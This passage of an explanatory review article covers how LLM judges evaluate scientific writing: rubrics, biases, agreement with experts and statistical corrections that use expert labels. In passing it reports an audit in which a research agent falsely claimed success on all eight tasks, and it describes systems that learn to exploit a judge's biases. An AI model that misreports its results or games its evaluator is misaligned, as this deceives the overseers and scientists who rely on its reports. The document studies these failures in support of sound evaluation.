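| Cites a trial for the size of the effect | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claims that regular drinkers are immune | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Answer A wins by one point. If every criterion counted for one point and the false claim for minus one, the answers would tie at two points each. The weights reflect the researcher's view of what matters, and another specialist might well prefer B for its caution.

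A rubric can also let a bad answer pass. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes two ways this happens, and both could easily occur in this example. If the researcher had forgotten the last criterion, A would have scored 8 out of 10 despite its false claim. If the first criterion had asked only for "the size of the effect", an answer claiming that coffee reduces sleep by ten minutes would have earned all four points.

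When a rubric spells out the expected content, the choice of judge matters much less. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small, cheap models with a rubric gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive models did. The choice of model explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the models disagreed more. But nearly all of the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric, and a literature review has no official answer. Specialists can list some of what a good review must contain, but a review will get no credit for good points they didn't think of.

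How rubric points are combined also affects agreement with experts. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), three experts rated research reports for breadth, depth and overall quality. A score that accounted for dependencies between the rubric's criteria had a rank correlation of 0.83 with their overall ratings, compared with 0.60 for a simple count of the criteria covered.

### Who writes the rubric

Experts are the obvious people to write rubrics, but each question needs its own. *PaperBench*, a 2025 test of whether AI agents can reproduce machine learning papers, uses rubrics written with the papers' authors. These rubrics contain 8,316 separately gradable outcomes. The best automatic judge reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human experts' verdicts, but few evaluators can produce rubrics of that size.

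A language model can write a rubric in seconds. In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such rubrics match existing ones for judging reproductions of papers. They turned the existing rubrics into checklists, had two models write their own under four set-ups, and compared both the meaning of the criteria and the scores the rubrics gave to the same work. When the models had extra help, the scores agreed substantially more, and the best set-up came close to the human baseline. The criteria also became more similar in meaning, but by less.

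Hong and colleagues also found that the models' rubrics were often too fine-grained, favoured high scores and adapted less to the field of the paper. Excessive detail can inflate a score. For example, an expert's rubric might have one criterion for the description of a trial and one for its main finding. If a model splits the description into six criteria, an answer that gets the description right and the finding wrong scores 6 out of 7 instead of 1 out of 2.

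Model-written rubrics can also cover the right topics without specifying what a correct answer contains. When *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compared rubrics for financial research, those from standard automatic methods covered most of the experts' criteria but left out the expected values. The paper's own expert-guided method included those values more often. Without its values, the first criterion in the caffeine rubric would become the vague version that accepts ten minutes.

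Some studies find a larger gap between human-written and model-written rubrics. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to tell apart. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy on these pairs by 27% on average. The models' rubrics focused on format and length and neglected unstated requirements, such as the feasibility of a plan. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) found that a model applies its own criteria consistently, but that the scores are less reliable when another model applies those criteria. An evaluator who writes a rubric with one model and judges with another should therefore test that combination.

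Skalnes and colleagues tested whether improving an answer on a model-written rubric also improves it on an expert's. For 105 health questions that had expert rubrics, they had three models write their own rubrics. GPT-5.6-Terra, which had written the answers, then edited each one as little as possible to meet every model-written criterion. The researchers scored the edited answers on the expert rubric. They also did the reverse, editing the answers to fail every criterion.

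| Edit to the answers | Effect on the expert rubric |
|---|---|
| Meet every criterion written by Claude Opus 5 | The answers met 11% of the expert criteria they had missed |
| Meet every criterion written by either of the two other models | No significant gain |
| Fail every criterion written by any of the three models | The answers lost 55–70% of the expert criteria they had met |

A model-written rubric can therefore warn a developer that a new version has become much worse, but it's a poor target for improvement. The usual comparisons didn't show this contrast. In them, all three models' rubrics looked mediocre, with few significant differences between them. The strong result for failing answers may also be partly due to the crude edit, because an answer rewritten to fail everything is probably bad by any standard.

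One compromise is for a model to draft the rubric and an expert to correct it. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents an automatic drafting method, recommends this for every rubric the method produces and argues that it still takes far less time than writing one from scratch. The expert should also check for missing criteria, which is harder than correcting the listed ones. One way is to write down the three or four most important points before reading the draft.

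Evaluators can also test a draft rubric on texts whose ranking they already know. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) did this with expert-written sections and model-written continuations. The first automatic rubrics scored the model's text above the experts'. The researchers then had a second model repeatedly revise the rubric-writing instructions, and from the fourth round the experts' text scored higher. But the revised rubrics also rewarded sections that read like miniature papers. The test assumes that the experts' version is better, which may be wrong for some passages.

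### RAND's comparison of five methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested how best to give a rubric to a judge. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, compares five methods:

- **Single rubric:** the judge gets the whole rubric in one prompt and returns one score.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric with more detail, examples and rules for edge cases.
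- **List of items:** the judge answers yes or no to each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the answers.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model breaks the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, and a program tunes the weights on artificial examples.
- **DSPy:** a program of that name rewrites the prompt again and again to reduce the error on artificial examples.

Dev and colleagues used four collections of texts that experts had already scored: 48 answers about biological techniques, 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA, 235 school essays and 596 replies to harmful requests. They measured the average gap between the judge's score and the experts', as a percentage of the scale. They didn't try every method on every collection. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, the largest judge in its family.

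| Method | Biology answers | DNA-ordering logs | School essays | Replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.0 | 3.8 | 13.4 | 9.8 |
| Metaprompting | 12.9 | 13.3 | 13.1 | 43.6 |
| List of items | 14.4 | 8.6 | – | – |
| Criteria decomposition | – | – | 13.6 | 23.5 |
| DSPy | 12.2 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 46.9 |

The single rubric came closest to the experts on three of the four collections. Across the five judges and four collections, it was best or tied for best in 15 of 20 cases. On the biology answers, the closest material here to scientific writing, it led two of the other methods by less than one point, well within the margin of error.

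The report's headline result, that the single rubric cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points, shows the benefit of a stronger judge, because the baseline judges used the same rubric. The baselines were a small GPT-4.1 model on the DNA logs and an older model called Prometheus on the replies to harmful requests. The table is a better basis for comparing the methods.

The elaborate methods probably failed for different reasons. Dev and colleagues suggest that DSPy fitted the artificial examples too closely. On the DNA logs, four of the five judges had the same 18.8% error with DSPy, which suggests that the tuned prompts made them give almost every log the same score. Metaprompting may have added details that distracted the judge.

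Small judge models did better when they scored one rubric item at a time. On the biology answers, where a rubric could have up to 22 items, this cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. The larger GPT models could handle the whole rubric in one prompt. All the judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may have even less need to score items separately.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. Three research assistants with little biology training had an average error of 18.7% on the biology answers, against 12.0% for GPT-4.1. Adjusting for differences between individual graders reduced the gap to 1.5 points, which was no longer significant. On the essays, the gap was 3 points and significant. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much, so it is a reasonable replacement for non-experts on tasks like these, but the comparison doesn't show that it could replace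 a biologist.

### A judge that agrees with experts

The scores in RAND's comparison came from rubrics with fixed scales. Judges often have the looser task of choosing the better of two research reports. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) describe a method for finding research ideas that are plausible but that nobody in the field is likely to think of. To evaluate it, they needed thousands of comparisons between reports and between ideas, too many for experts to make. They therefore first tested whether GPT-5.5, as a judge, agreed with experts on ten pairs of reports written by an AI research system.

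They recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and five of them judged each pair. The experts didn't know which method had produced which report, and got the same criteria as the judge.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Judge with individual experts | 68% (95% interval 54–80%) |
| Experts with each other | 58% |
| Judge with the majority of the five experts | 8 of 10 pairs |

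The experts' own agreement of 58% was close to chance, so the 68% is less impressive than it looks. If there were no ties and all 50 had tossed coins, two experts would have agreed half the time on average, and about 9% of such studies would have found agreement of 58% or more. The five experts must often have split three to two.

Those splits also limit how well any judge could have done. A judge that sided with the majority every time would have agreed with individual experts at most 72% or 76% of the time, depending on how the five votes on each of the ten pairs were divided. Only those two maximums fit all three figures. The actual judge came close to that limit. As in Hwang and colleagues' study, a judge can beat individual experts in this way without understanding the reports better than they do.

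The result is also imprecise, because eight matches out of ten pairs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The test covered only comparisons of reports. Artiles and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to compare 50 ideas from each method, but told it to pick the idea that was plausible but more likely to open a new way of looking at a problem. The new method won 55.6% of its comparisons and Claude Opus 4.7 won 48.9%. When ten human raters scored a smaller set of ideas, the two methods tied at 4.03 out of five. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells tools for finding research ideas, so an independent repeat with more pairs would be useful.

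### A judge that misses errors

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion. The researchers inserted known failures into the work of AI research agents, affecting reasoning, tool use and the quality of the final report, and tested whether judges could detect them. Even the best judges had an overall accuracy below 55%, and they did especially badly at verifying evidence.

Both results can be true because the two studies set different tasks. In the first, the judge had to predict which report experts would prefer. In the second, it had to find a fault that was either there or not. Suppose one report is well organised but rests on an invented measurement, and its rival is clumsy but sound. If nobody checks the measurement, the experts and the judge will probably all choose the first report, so the judge will agree with the experts but miss the error.

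Agreement with experts is some evidence that a judge can pick the drafts readers will like, but a developer who wants to catch invented results needs to test the judge on texts with planted failures.

Judges also do badly if they can't see the evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges that saw only a text with judges that also saw its source. On answers that contained no errors, the judges without the source marked 73–80% of the text as wrong, against 25–57% for those that had it. Judges with the source also found 40% more of the real errors, though only when the scoring accepted loose matches. On 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the accuracy of judges without the source differed by at most about two percentage points across three models of increasing capability. Even a more capable model needs to read a particular paper to know what it found.

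Some judges can look for evidence themselves. In *SA-Bench* (2026), a judge searched the code written to reproduce a paper and scored how faithfully it implemented each claim. People who checked 200 of its scores agreed with about 87%. They reviewed the judge's scores instead of scoring the code independently, so the figure may be somewhat high. Most disagreements were about whether a core method was incomplete or missing, which is partly a matter of definition.

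Even with the right files, a judge may have to rerun a calculation to find an error. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes such errors, including a wrong unit and test data that leaked into training. The paper's judge can run the research agent's code and must support its claims with line numbers, file names or exact values. A separate program then rejects vague or recycled comments. An evaluator can require the same kind of evidence from any judge, because a verdict that points to a line of code is much easier to check than a mark out of ten.

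### Known biases and how to test for them

Judges also favour certain texts for reasons that have nothing to do with quality. The easiest of these biases to measure is the effect of order. When a judge compares two texts, it may favour whichever comes first or, less often, second. Swapping them reveals this. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of reviews by systems X and Y in both orders, with these results:

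| Judge's choices in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| X both times | 35 |
| Y both times | 35 |
| Whichever came first | 24 |
| Whichever came second | 6 |

The two systems are equally good by this judge's verdicts. But an evaluator who always put X first would have reported that X won 59% of the comparisons (35 + 24), and one who always put X second would have reported 41%. Using both orders gives 50% and shows that position alone decided 30 of the 100 pairs, which is a good reason to count those pairs as ties. Artiles and colleagues used both orders when GPT-5.5 compared their research reports.

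Testing one pair of texts once is not enough to measure position bias, because its size and direction can change. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites work in which the bias varied with the judge, the task and the gap in quality between the texts. It also cites a large audit in which judges gave very consistent verdicts when comparisons were repeated, but had severe position bias. Running the same comparison ten times in one order would not reveal this bias.

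Leniency is harder to detect, because a high average score may mean that the texts are good. The simplest test is to plant errors. An evaluator copies 20 sound reviews and changes one important fact in each copy, for instance by reversing the result of the main trial. The judge then compares each copy with its original, in random order. A judge that can't detect the errors will prefer the original about half the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation only if the judge prefers the original in at least 15 of the 20 pairs. The evaluator should also have the judge score the two versions separately, since a judge may detect an error when comparing two otherwise identical texts and still give the faulty one full marks on its own.

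YESciEval, a 2025 framework for judging answers to scientific questions, tests judges with answers altered to fool them. It takes model-written answers and damages them, subtly or obviously, on one of nine qualities at a time, such as coherence, completeness or correctness. A judge that scores the damaged answers nearly as high as the originals is too generous on the quality that was damaged. YESciEval also trains open models on such answers to make them stricter judges. A judge that learns to recognise one kind of damage may still miss others, so it should be tested on errors that were not in its training data.

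Padding some of the answers shows whether a judge rewards length, as it does with human raters. If the rubric awards points for specific content, padding should not change the score. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no preference for longer answers when its judges had a rubric. Open-ended criteria such as "thorough" make it much easier for a judge to reward length.

Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes experiments in which judges gave higher scores to text they recognised as their own. The effect was linked to how predictable the words were to the judge, and a model's own writing is predictable to it. To test for this, an evaluator can have models from two companies score both their own and each other's reviews. Suppose judge X gives its own company's reviews 8.1 and the rival's 7.4, while judge Y gives its own company's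 8.0 and the rival's 7.5. Each judge favours its own side by at least half a point, but the two sets of reviews average 7.8 and 7.7 across both judges, so there is little evidence of a real difference in quality.

Averaging over several judges reduces this bias, but only to the extent that their preferences differ. Models trained on similar texts may share preferences, so they can all make the same mistake. Artiles and colleagues avoided part of the problem by having one model, Claude Opus 4.7, write up the ideas from every method, so that prose style couldn't favour any of them.

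### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

The biases matter most when nobody checks the judge's decisions. Some AI systems that write whole research papers use an automatic reviewer to decide which papers to keep. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, studies found that such reviewers inflated the scores of papers written by language models, rewarded confident overclaiming and penalised statements that disclosed risks or criticised the work. An honest limitations section could therefore lower a paper's score.

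BadScientist (2025) tested AI reviewers on fabricated papers. A program wrote papers about experiments that nobody had carried out, using only tricks of presentation to make them convincing. AI reviewers gave many of these papers scores high enough for acceptance. Sometimes a reviewer noted signs of fabrication and still recommended the paper, so the problem was partly in how the reviewers turned their comments into a score. An evaluator can prevent this by sending any paper suspected of containing invented data to a person, whatever its total score.

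The system that wrote a paper is also an unreliable source on whether the work succeeded. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an audit in which a research agent reported success on all eight of its tasks, although none passed verification. The false reports stopped only when the researchers added checks that the agent couldn't skip. A judge that reads only the agent's report can't detect such false claims, and is more likely to accept them if the report is well written.

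Repeatedly revising a paper to satisfy a language-model judge makes the judge's scores less reliable, just as training a model on factuality scores can make those scores less reliable. A system that keeps every change that raises the score will keep real improvements, but also changes that exploit the judge's biases, such as more confident wording. To find out whether the paper got better, an evaluator should use a judge, and if possible a rubric, that played no part in the revisions.

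### Building expert preferences into the judge

In most of the methods above, a judge applies general standards or checks the text against a list of facts. GREP, a 2025 method for evaluating the related-work sections of scientific papers, is also meant to reflect a particular expert's preferences. Researchers disagree strongly about how to write these sections, which describe earlier research and explain how the new paper differs from it. Some want each earlier paper discussed in turn, while others want them grouped by theme.

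GREP splits the evaluation into small questions instead of asking for one score. Some cover ordinary standards, such as whether the section cites the right papers and describes them correctly, and others cover the expert's preferences. For each question, the LLM judge gets contrasting examples of good and bad text that show what the expert would accept. The developers report that the scores agree strongly with experts' assessments and are more robust than those of ordinary LLM judges. They also found that leading models struggled to write sections that passed the basic checks, and mostly failed to improve after feedback.

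With separate questions, a scientist can see why a section scored badly and disagree with one verdict without rejecting the rest. Which preferences the judge should have depends on its use. A researcher who uses GREP on drafts of their own paper wants a judge that shares their preferences. But if a judge fitted to one expert compared two commercial systems, its scores would reflect only that expert's opinion, however many texts it scored. Hwang and colleagues' experts differed in how much weight they gave coverage and citations, so the winner could depend on whose preferences were built into the judge.

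An evaluator comparing systems for a wider public would need examples from several experts and a way to handle their disagreements. One option is to build a judge for each expert and report how often the judges choose the same winner. Other experts should also test any judge, because agreement with the experts who supplied its examples would show only that it had learned their preferences.

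## Combining a small expert sample with automatic scores

An automatic judge that often disagrees with experts can still help to measure a system if the evaluator knows how far the judge's scores differ from theirs. The judge scores every text, experts label a small random subset, and the evaluator uses the differences on that subset to correct the judge's total.

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its system's literature reviews a specialist would consider fit to use. An LLM judge passes 80% of 2,000 reviews. Specialists then read another 200 reviews, drawn at random from the same users' requests, and the LLM judge also scores them.

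| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The experts pass 70% of the 200 reviews and the judge passes 80%, so the judge is too lenient.

### Two corrections

The simpler correction comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They wrote it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a large number of machine predictions, for example of protein structures. It adds the average difference between expert and judge to the judge's total:

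$$0.80 + (0.70 - 0.80) = 0.70.$$

The older correction comes from medicine. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen showed how to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses two rates. The judge's hit rate $h$ is the share of good reviews (those the expert passes) that the judge also passes, here 130/140, or 0.93. Its false-alarm rate $a$ is the share of bad reviews that it passes, here 30/60, or 0.50. If the true share of good reviews is $\theta$, the judge passes a share $p = \theta h + (1-\theta)a$. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, solve this for $\theta$:

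$$\theta = \frac{p - a}{h - a} = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{0.93 - 0.50} = 0.70.$$

The two corrections agree here because the judge passed the same share of both sets of reviews. If it had passed 76% of the 2,000 reviews, the first correction would have given 66% and the second 61%.

### How much the judge adds

Correcting the judge removes its bias, but the result may be no more precise than the experts' labels alone. The standard error of 200 expert labels with a 70% pass rate is

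$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032,$$

or 3.2 points. For prediction-powered inference, the standard error depends on how much the judge's verdict minus the expert's varies from text to text (a variance of 0.19 here) and how much the judge's own verdicts vary (0.16):

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19}{200} + \frac{0.16}{2000}} \approx 0.032.$$

The judge's 2,000 verdicts have therefore added almost nothing.

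A better judge would improve the precision much more. Suppose the judge and the expert disagree on only 10 of the 200 reviews, with the judge passing six that the expert fails and the expert passing four that the judge fails. Suppose also that the judge passes 71% of the 2,000. The standard error then falls to 1.9 points, and matching that with expert labels alone would take about 600 of them.

| Method | Standard error if judge and expert differ on 40 of 200 | If they differ on 10 of 200 |
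|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 0.9 points (estimate 80%) | 1.0 points (estimate 71%) |
| 200 expert labels alone | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Rogan and Gladen | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Prediction-powered, with tuned weight | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The corrected estimate is 70% in every case. The uncorrected judge's estimate has the smallest standard error, but in the middle column its 95% interval runs from about 78% to 82%, entirely above the correct value of 70%.

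Rogan and Gladen's correction does worse than the expert labels alone in the middle column because dividing by $h - a$, which is 0.43, more than doubles every uncertainty in the numerator. The false-alarm rate is also estimated from only 60 bad reviews. Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. A rapid test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant people, or 5.3%, and the correction lowered the estimated rate of HIV infection to 2.4%. But that estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the validation study had only 32 uninfected people.

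The last row of the table uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{experts' average} + \lambda \times (\text{judge's average on the 2,000} - \text{judge's average on the 200}).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The evaluator calculates the best $\lambda$ from the data, which is about 0.5 for the weaker judge and 0.8 for the better one. In large samples, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the expert labels alone.

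If the judge scores far more texts than the experts do, the share of expert labels it saves is roughly the square of its correlation with the experts' scores. The weaker judge has a correlation of 0.49 with the experts, so it can save at most about 24% of the labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. If GPT-5.2 and the people each chose the first answer about half the time, the correlation would be 0.37 and the saving roughly 13%.

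In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when Rogan and Gladen's correction gives a better estimate than using the same labels as a plain expert sample. By their formula, if half the texts are good, the judge must correctly classify at least 85% of the good texts and 85% of the bad ones. If 90% are good, both thresholds rise to roughly 93%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier set of questions, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it.

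The confidence interval matters as much as the estimate, and Rogan and Gladen's own interval performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues therefore use a later version, which adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. In simulations with 1,000 texts and 200 labels, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did.

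### When the correction fails

Both corrections assume that the judge makes the same mistakes on the labelled texts as on the rest. A random subset ensures this apart from chance, but evaluators are often tempted to choose the subset in other ways. Suppose the company's experts read 100 reviews that the judge passed and 100 that it failed. By the rates in the first table, the experts would pass about 81 of the first hundred and 25 of the second, or 53% in all, whereas the judge passed 50%. Adding this three-point difference to the judge's overall pass rate of 80% gives 83%. Rogan and Gladen's formula gives 106%, an impossible value and a sign that the rates don't fit the sample.

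The labels are still usable if the evaluator weights each group by its real share. The judge passes 80% of reviews and fails 20%, so the estimate is $0.8 \times 0.81 + 0.2 \times 0.25$, or 70%.

Evaluators can also spoil the subset by using early results to decide what the experts label next or when they stop. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI don't allow for this, though some recent ones do. A related mistake is to improve the judge's prompt on the 200 labelled reviews and then use the same reviews for the correction. The judge will look more accurate on those reviews than it is on the other 2,000, so prompt development needs a separate set of labels.

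Labels are expensive, so evaluators also like to reuse old ones, and the two corrections then give different results. Suppose users ask harder questions the following month and only half the reviews are good, while the judge's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. The judge now passes 71% of reviews. Subtracting last month's 10 points gives 61%, but Rogan and Gladen's formula gives the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. The formula also lets the evaluator label more good texts or more bad ones, whichever reduces the uncertainty most, although with literature reviews nobody knows which are bad until an expert has read them.

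But the judge's rates may well change too. A new subject may contain errors that the judge can't recognise, and a new system may write in a style that the judge tends to pass. Suppose a second system's reviews are also 70% good, but its confident prose leads the judge to pass 60% of the bad ones instead of 50%. The judge then passes 83% of the reviews, and correcting with the old rates gives an estimate of 77% good. The two equally good systems now appear seven points apart, more than double the gap in the uncorrected scores.

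The problem is worse if developers have trained a system on the judge's score, because the system may have learned to produce bad texts that pass. Suppose the judge's pass rate rises from 80% to 90% while the true rate stays at 70%. Using last month's expert labels, one correction estimates the true rate at 80% and the other at 93%. Developers can find out that the true rate hasn't changed only by having experts label the trained system's own texts.

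The correction cannot fix wrong expert labels, because it moves the judge's total towards the experts' verdicts. If the experts passed every good review but also missed the faults in half of the bad ones, their pass rate would be 70% when the true rate was 40%. A judge that caught the faults would look too strict, and the correction would raise its accurate 40% towards 70%. Claims with known answers, hidden among the texts the experts rate, can reveal such errors, as they did in Huang and colleagues' study. Where experts disagree as a matter of taste, the corrected figure estimates how often experts like these would pass a review, so it changes with the choice of experts.

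### Comparing two systems on the same prompts

Evaluators often care less about a system's pass rate than about whether it is better than another system. The most efficient design usually gives both systems the same prompts and has experts score both answers to a random subset of them. The evaluator then applies the correction to the difference between the two systems' scores on each prompt.

Suppose systems X and Y answer the same 1,000 questions and an automatic judge scores every answer out of ten. Experts score both answers to 100 of the questions, chosen at random.

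| Questions | Judge's average lead for X | Experts' average lead for X |
|---|---|---|
| 100 that the experts read | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The other 900 | 0.4 | – |

The judge alone would put X about 0.4 ahead. If its score differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.05, so the lead looks certain. Now suppose that the experts' differences have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.6 with the judge's. The best weight for the judge is then 0.72, and the corrected lead is

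$$0.1 + 0.72 \times (0.4 - 0.5) \approx 0.03,$$

with a standard error of 0.16. The data give no reason to think that X is better. The experts' scores alone would have had a standard error of 0.20, so the judge did the work of about 48 extra expert comparisons.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, developed this method on six datasets from an annual machine translation competition. Estimates were generally more precise when both systems received the same inputs, although they prove that this need not hold for every dataset. They also propose ranking automatic scores by the share of expert labels each would save. For a pair of systems, this share is the squared correlation between their differences in expert labels and their differences in automatic scores, and the ranking uses the average over all pairs.

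This is a stricter test than the usual correlation over single texts. A judge may agree with experts largely because both give low marks to answers on hard questions. That agreement doesn't help compare two systems that answered the same questions, because question difficulty cancels out when one system's score is subtracted from the other's.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when an evaluator measures the judge's error rates on one system and reuses them for a competing system. The study used exam questions with official answers, so the true result was known. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

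| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan and Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan and Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered with tuned weight, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's hit rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. When the correction used the same rates for both models, it made the wrong result larger, and its interval still excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value.

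Fiedler recommends reporting the difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate for each system, which is a useful warning but doesn't catch every problem. On mathematics questions, the models were almost exactly level and the judge's rates for them were not significantly different, yet using shared rates still gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points. If two systems are close, the experts need to label texts from both.

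### Deciding whether a model can replace a rater

A correction needs new expert labels for each evaluation. Two recent tests instead assess whether a model is good enough to replace a human rater.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test in which at least three people rate the same 50 to 100 items. The evaluator leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. Because the model is cheaper, the test allows it to agree somewhat less well than the person, and this allowance is largest when the people are experts. The model passes if it meets this standard against at least half of the people.

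The result can depend on which quality is judged. On a set of expert-rated summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and for consistency with the source. Consistency is probably the quality that matters most in a scientific summary.

The model gets a generous allowance when it is compared with experts. It could still count as the winner if it matched the other raters at least as well as the expert did on 70% of items, and the expert matched them at least as well as the model did on 80%. A pass therefore means the model is an acceptable substitute at its price, but the expert may still be better.

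This test requires the same people to rate many of the same items, but experts who need an hour per report usually divide the reports among themselves. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares the agreement within the two sets of three. By default, the model passes if the evaluator can be confident that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if people's agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.40, so the evaluator must be confident that agreement stays above 0.56 after the swap.

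The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with one standard prompting method, and in 95 (47%) when the researchers counted each model's best method. The second figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best of up to five attempts on the same data. Passing depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passed on persuasiveness, so a pass on one task is weak evidence that a model will pass on another. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

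One dataset of small photographs had independent correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works where people are mostly right. It can't detect mistakes that the model and the people share, because it uses only their ratings.

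The test is also uninformative when human raters hardly agree, because replacing one inconsistent rater with another changes little. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. That would exclude the relevance verdicts in Hsu and colleagues' study of medical summaries, where the experts agreed no better than chance.

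For a single evaluation, the correction is usually a better use of expert time. A replacement test with 100 items and three raters takes 300 expert labels, and passing it doesn't remove the judge's bias from the total. The test is more useful to a team that will use the same judge for the same kind of text many times, though experts should still check a few texts in each round.

### Using the scores to choose what experts read

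An LLM judge that is too unreliable to measure quality may still help experts find the texts that need their attention. Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IDEAlign*, using comments by teachers and language models about pupils' mathematical reasoning and essays. Experienced teachers looked at three comments at a time and picked the one whose ideas differed most from the other two. The quarter of comments they picked most often counted as outliers. The researchers then checked how many of these were also in the quarter that an LLM judge picked most often.

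| Judge | Outliers found, mathematical reasoning | Outliers found, essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 71% |

A random quarter would contain about 25% of the outliers, so the judges helped. The percentages are rough because they appear to be based on only 15 outliers in one column and 21 in the other. The judges also did much better on easy cases. On mathematical reasoning, GPT-4.1 matched the teachers' majority choice 71% of the time when the teachers found the choice easy and 44% when they found it hard. Guessing would give 33%. Nam and colleagues conclude that a judge can reduce the experts' workload but not replace them.

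Suppose a company has 200 literature reviews, 20 of which contain a serious error. An automatic judge flags a quarter of the reviews, including 70% of those with a serious error. Experts who read the 50 flagged reviews would find 14 of the 20 bad ones, compared with about five if they read 50 at random.

The experts found 14 bad reviews among the 50 flagged ones, a rate of 28%. Six more are among the 150 unflagged reviews that nobody has read, so the true rate across all 200 is 10%. The experts should therefore also read a random sample of the unflagged reviews. If they read 30 and find one bad one, they would estimate that about 3% of the unflagged group, or five reviews, are bad, for a total of 19 out of 200. The estimate for the unflagged group is imprecise, because one bad review in 30 is compatible with a rate anywhere from almost zero to about 17%.

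The experts shouldn't know which reviews the judge flagged. An expert who expects errors in the flagged reviews will read them more severely and skim the others, which will make the judge look better than it is. Removing the judge's comments and mixing the two groups in random order prevents this.

### What a report should state

Many papers that use an LLM judge never compare its verdicts with people's. Even a paper that does so may give a single agreement figure, which isn't enough to recalculate a corrected result. Fiedler proposes a seven-point checklist for evaluations with an LLM judge. The following list draws on it and adds what a reader needs to check the expert sample:

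- The quantity that the evaluation estimates, such as the share of reviews that a specialist would pass, or the difference between two systems.
- The judge's model version, full prompt and number of runs, and whether anyone adjusted the prompt on the labelled texts.
- The rule for choosing the texts that experts labelled, with any weights, and whether the rule was fixed beforehand.
- Who the experts were, whether they saw the judge's verdicts, and how often two of them agreed on the same text.
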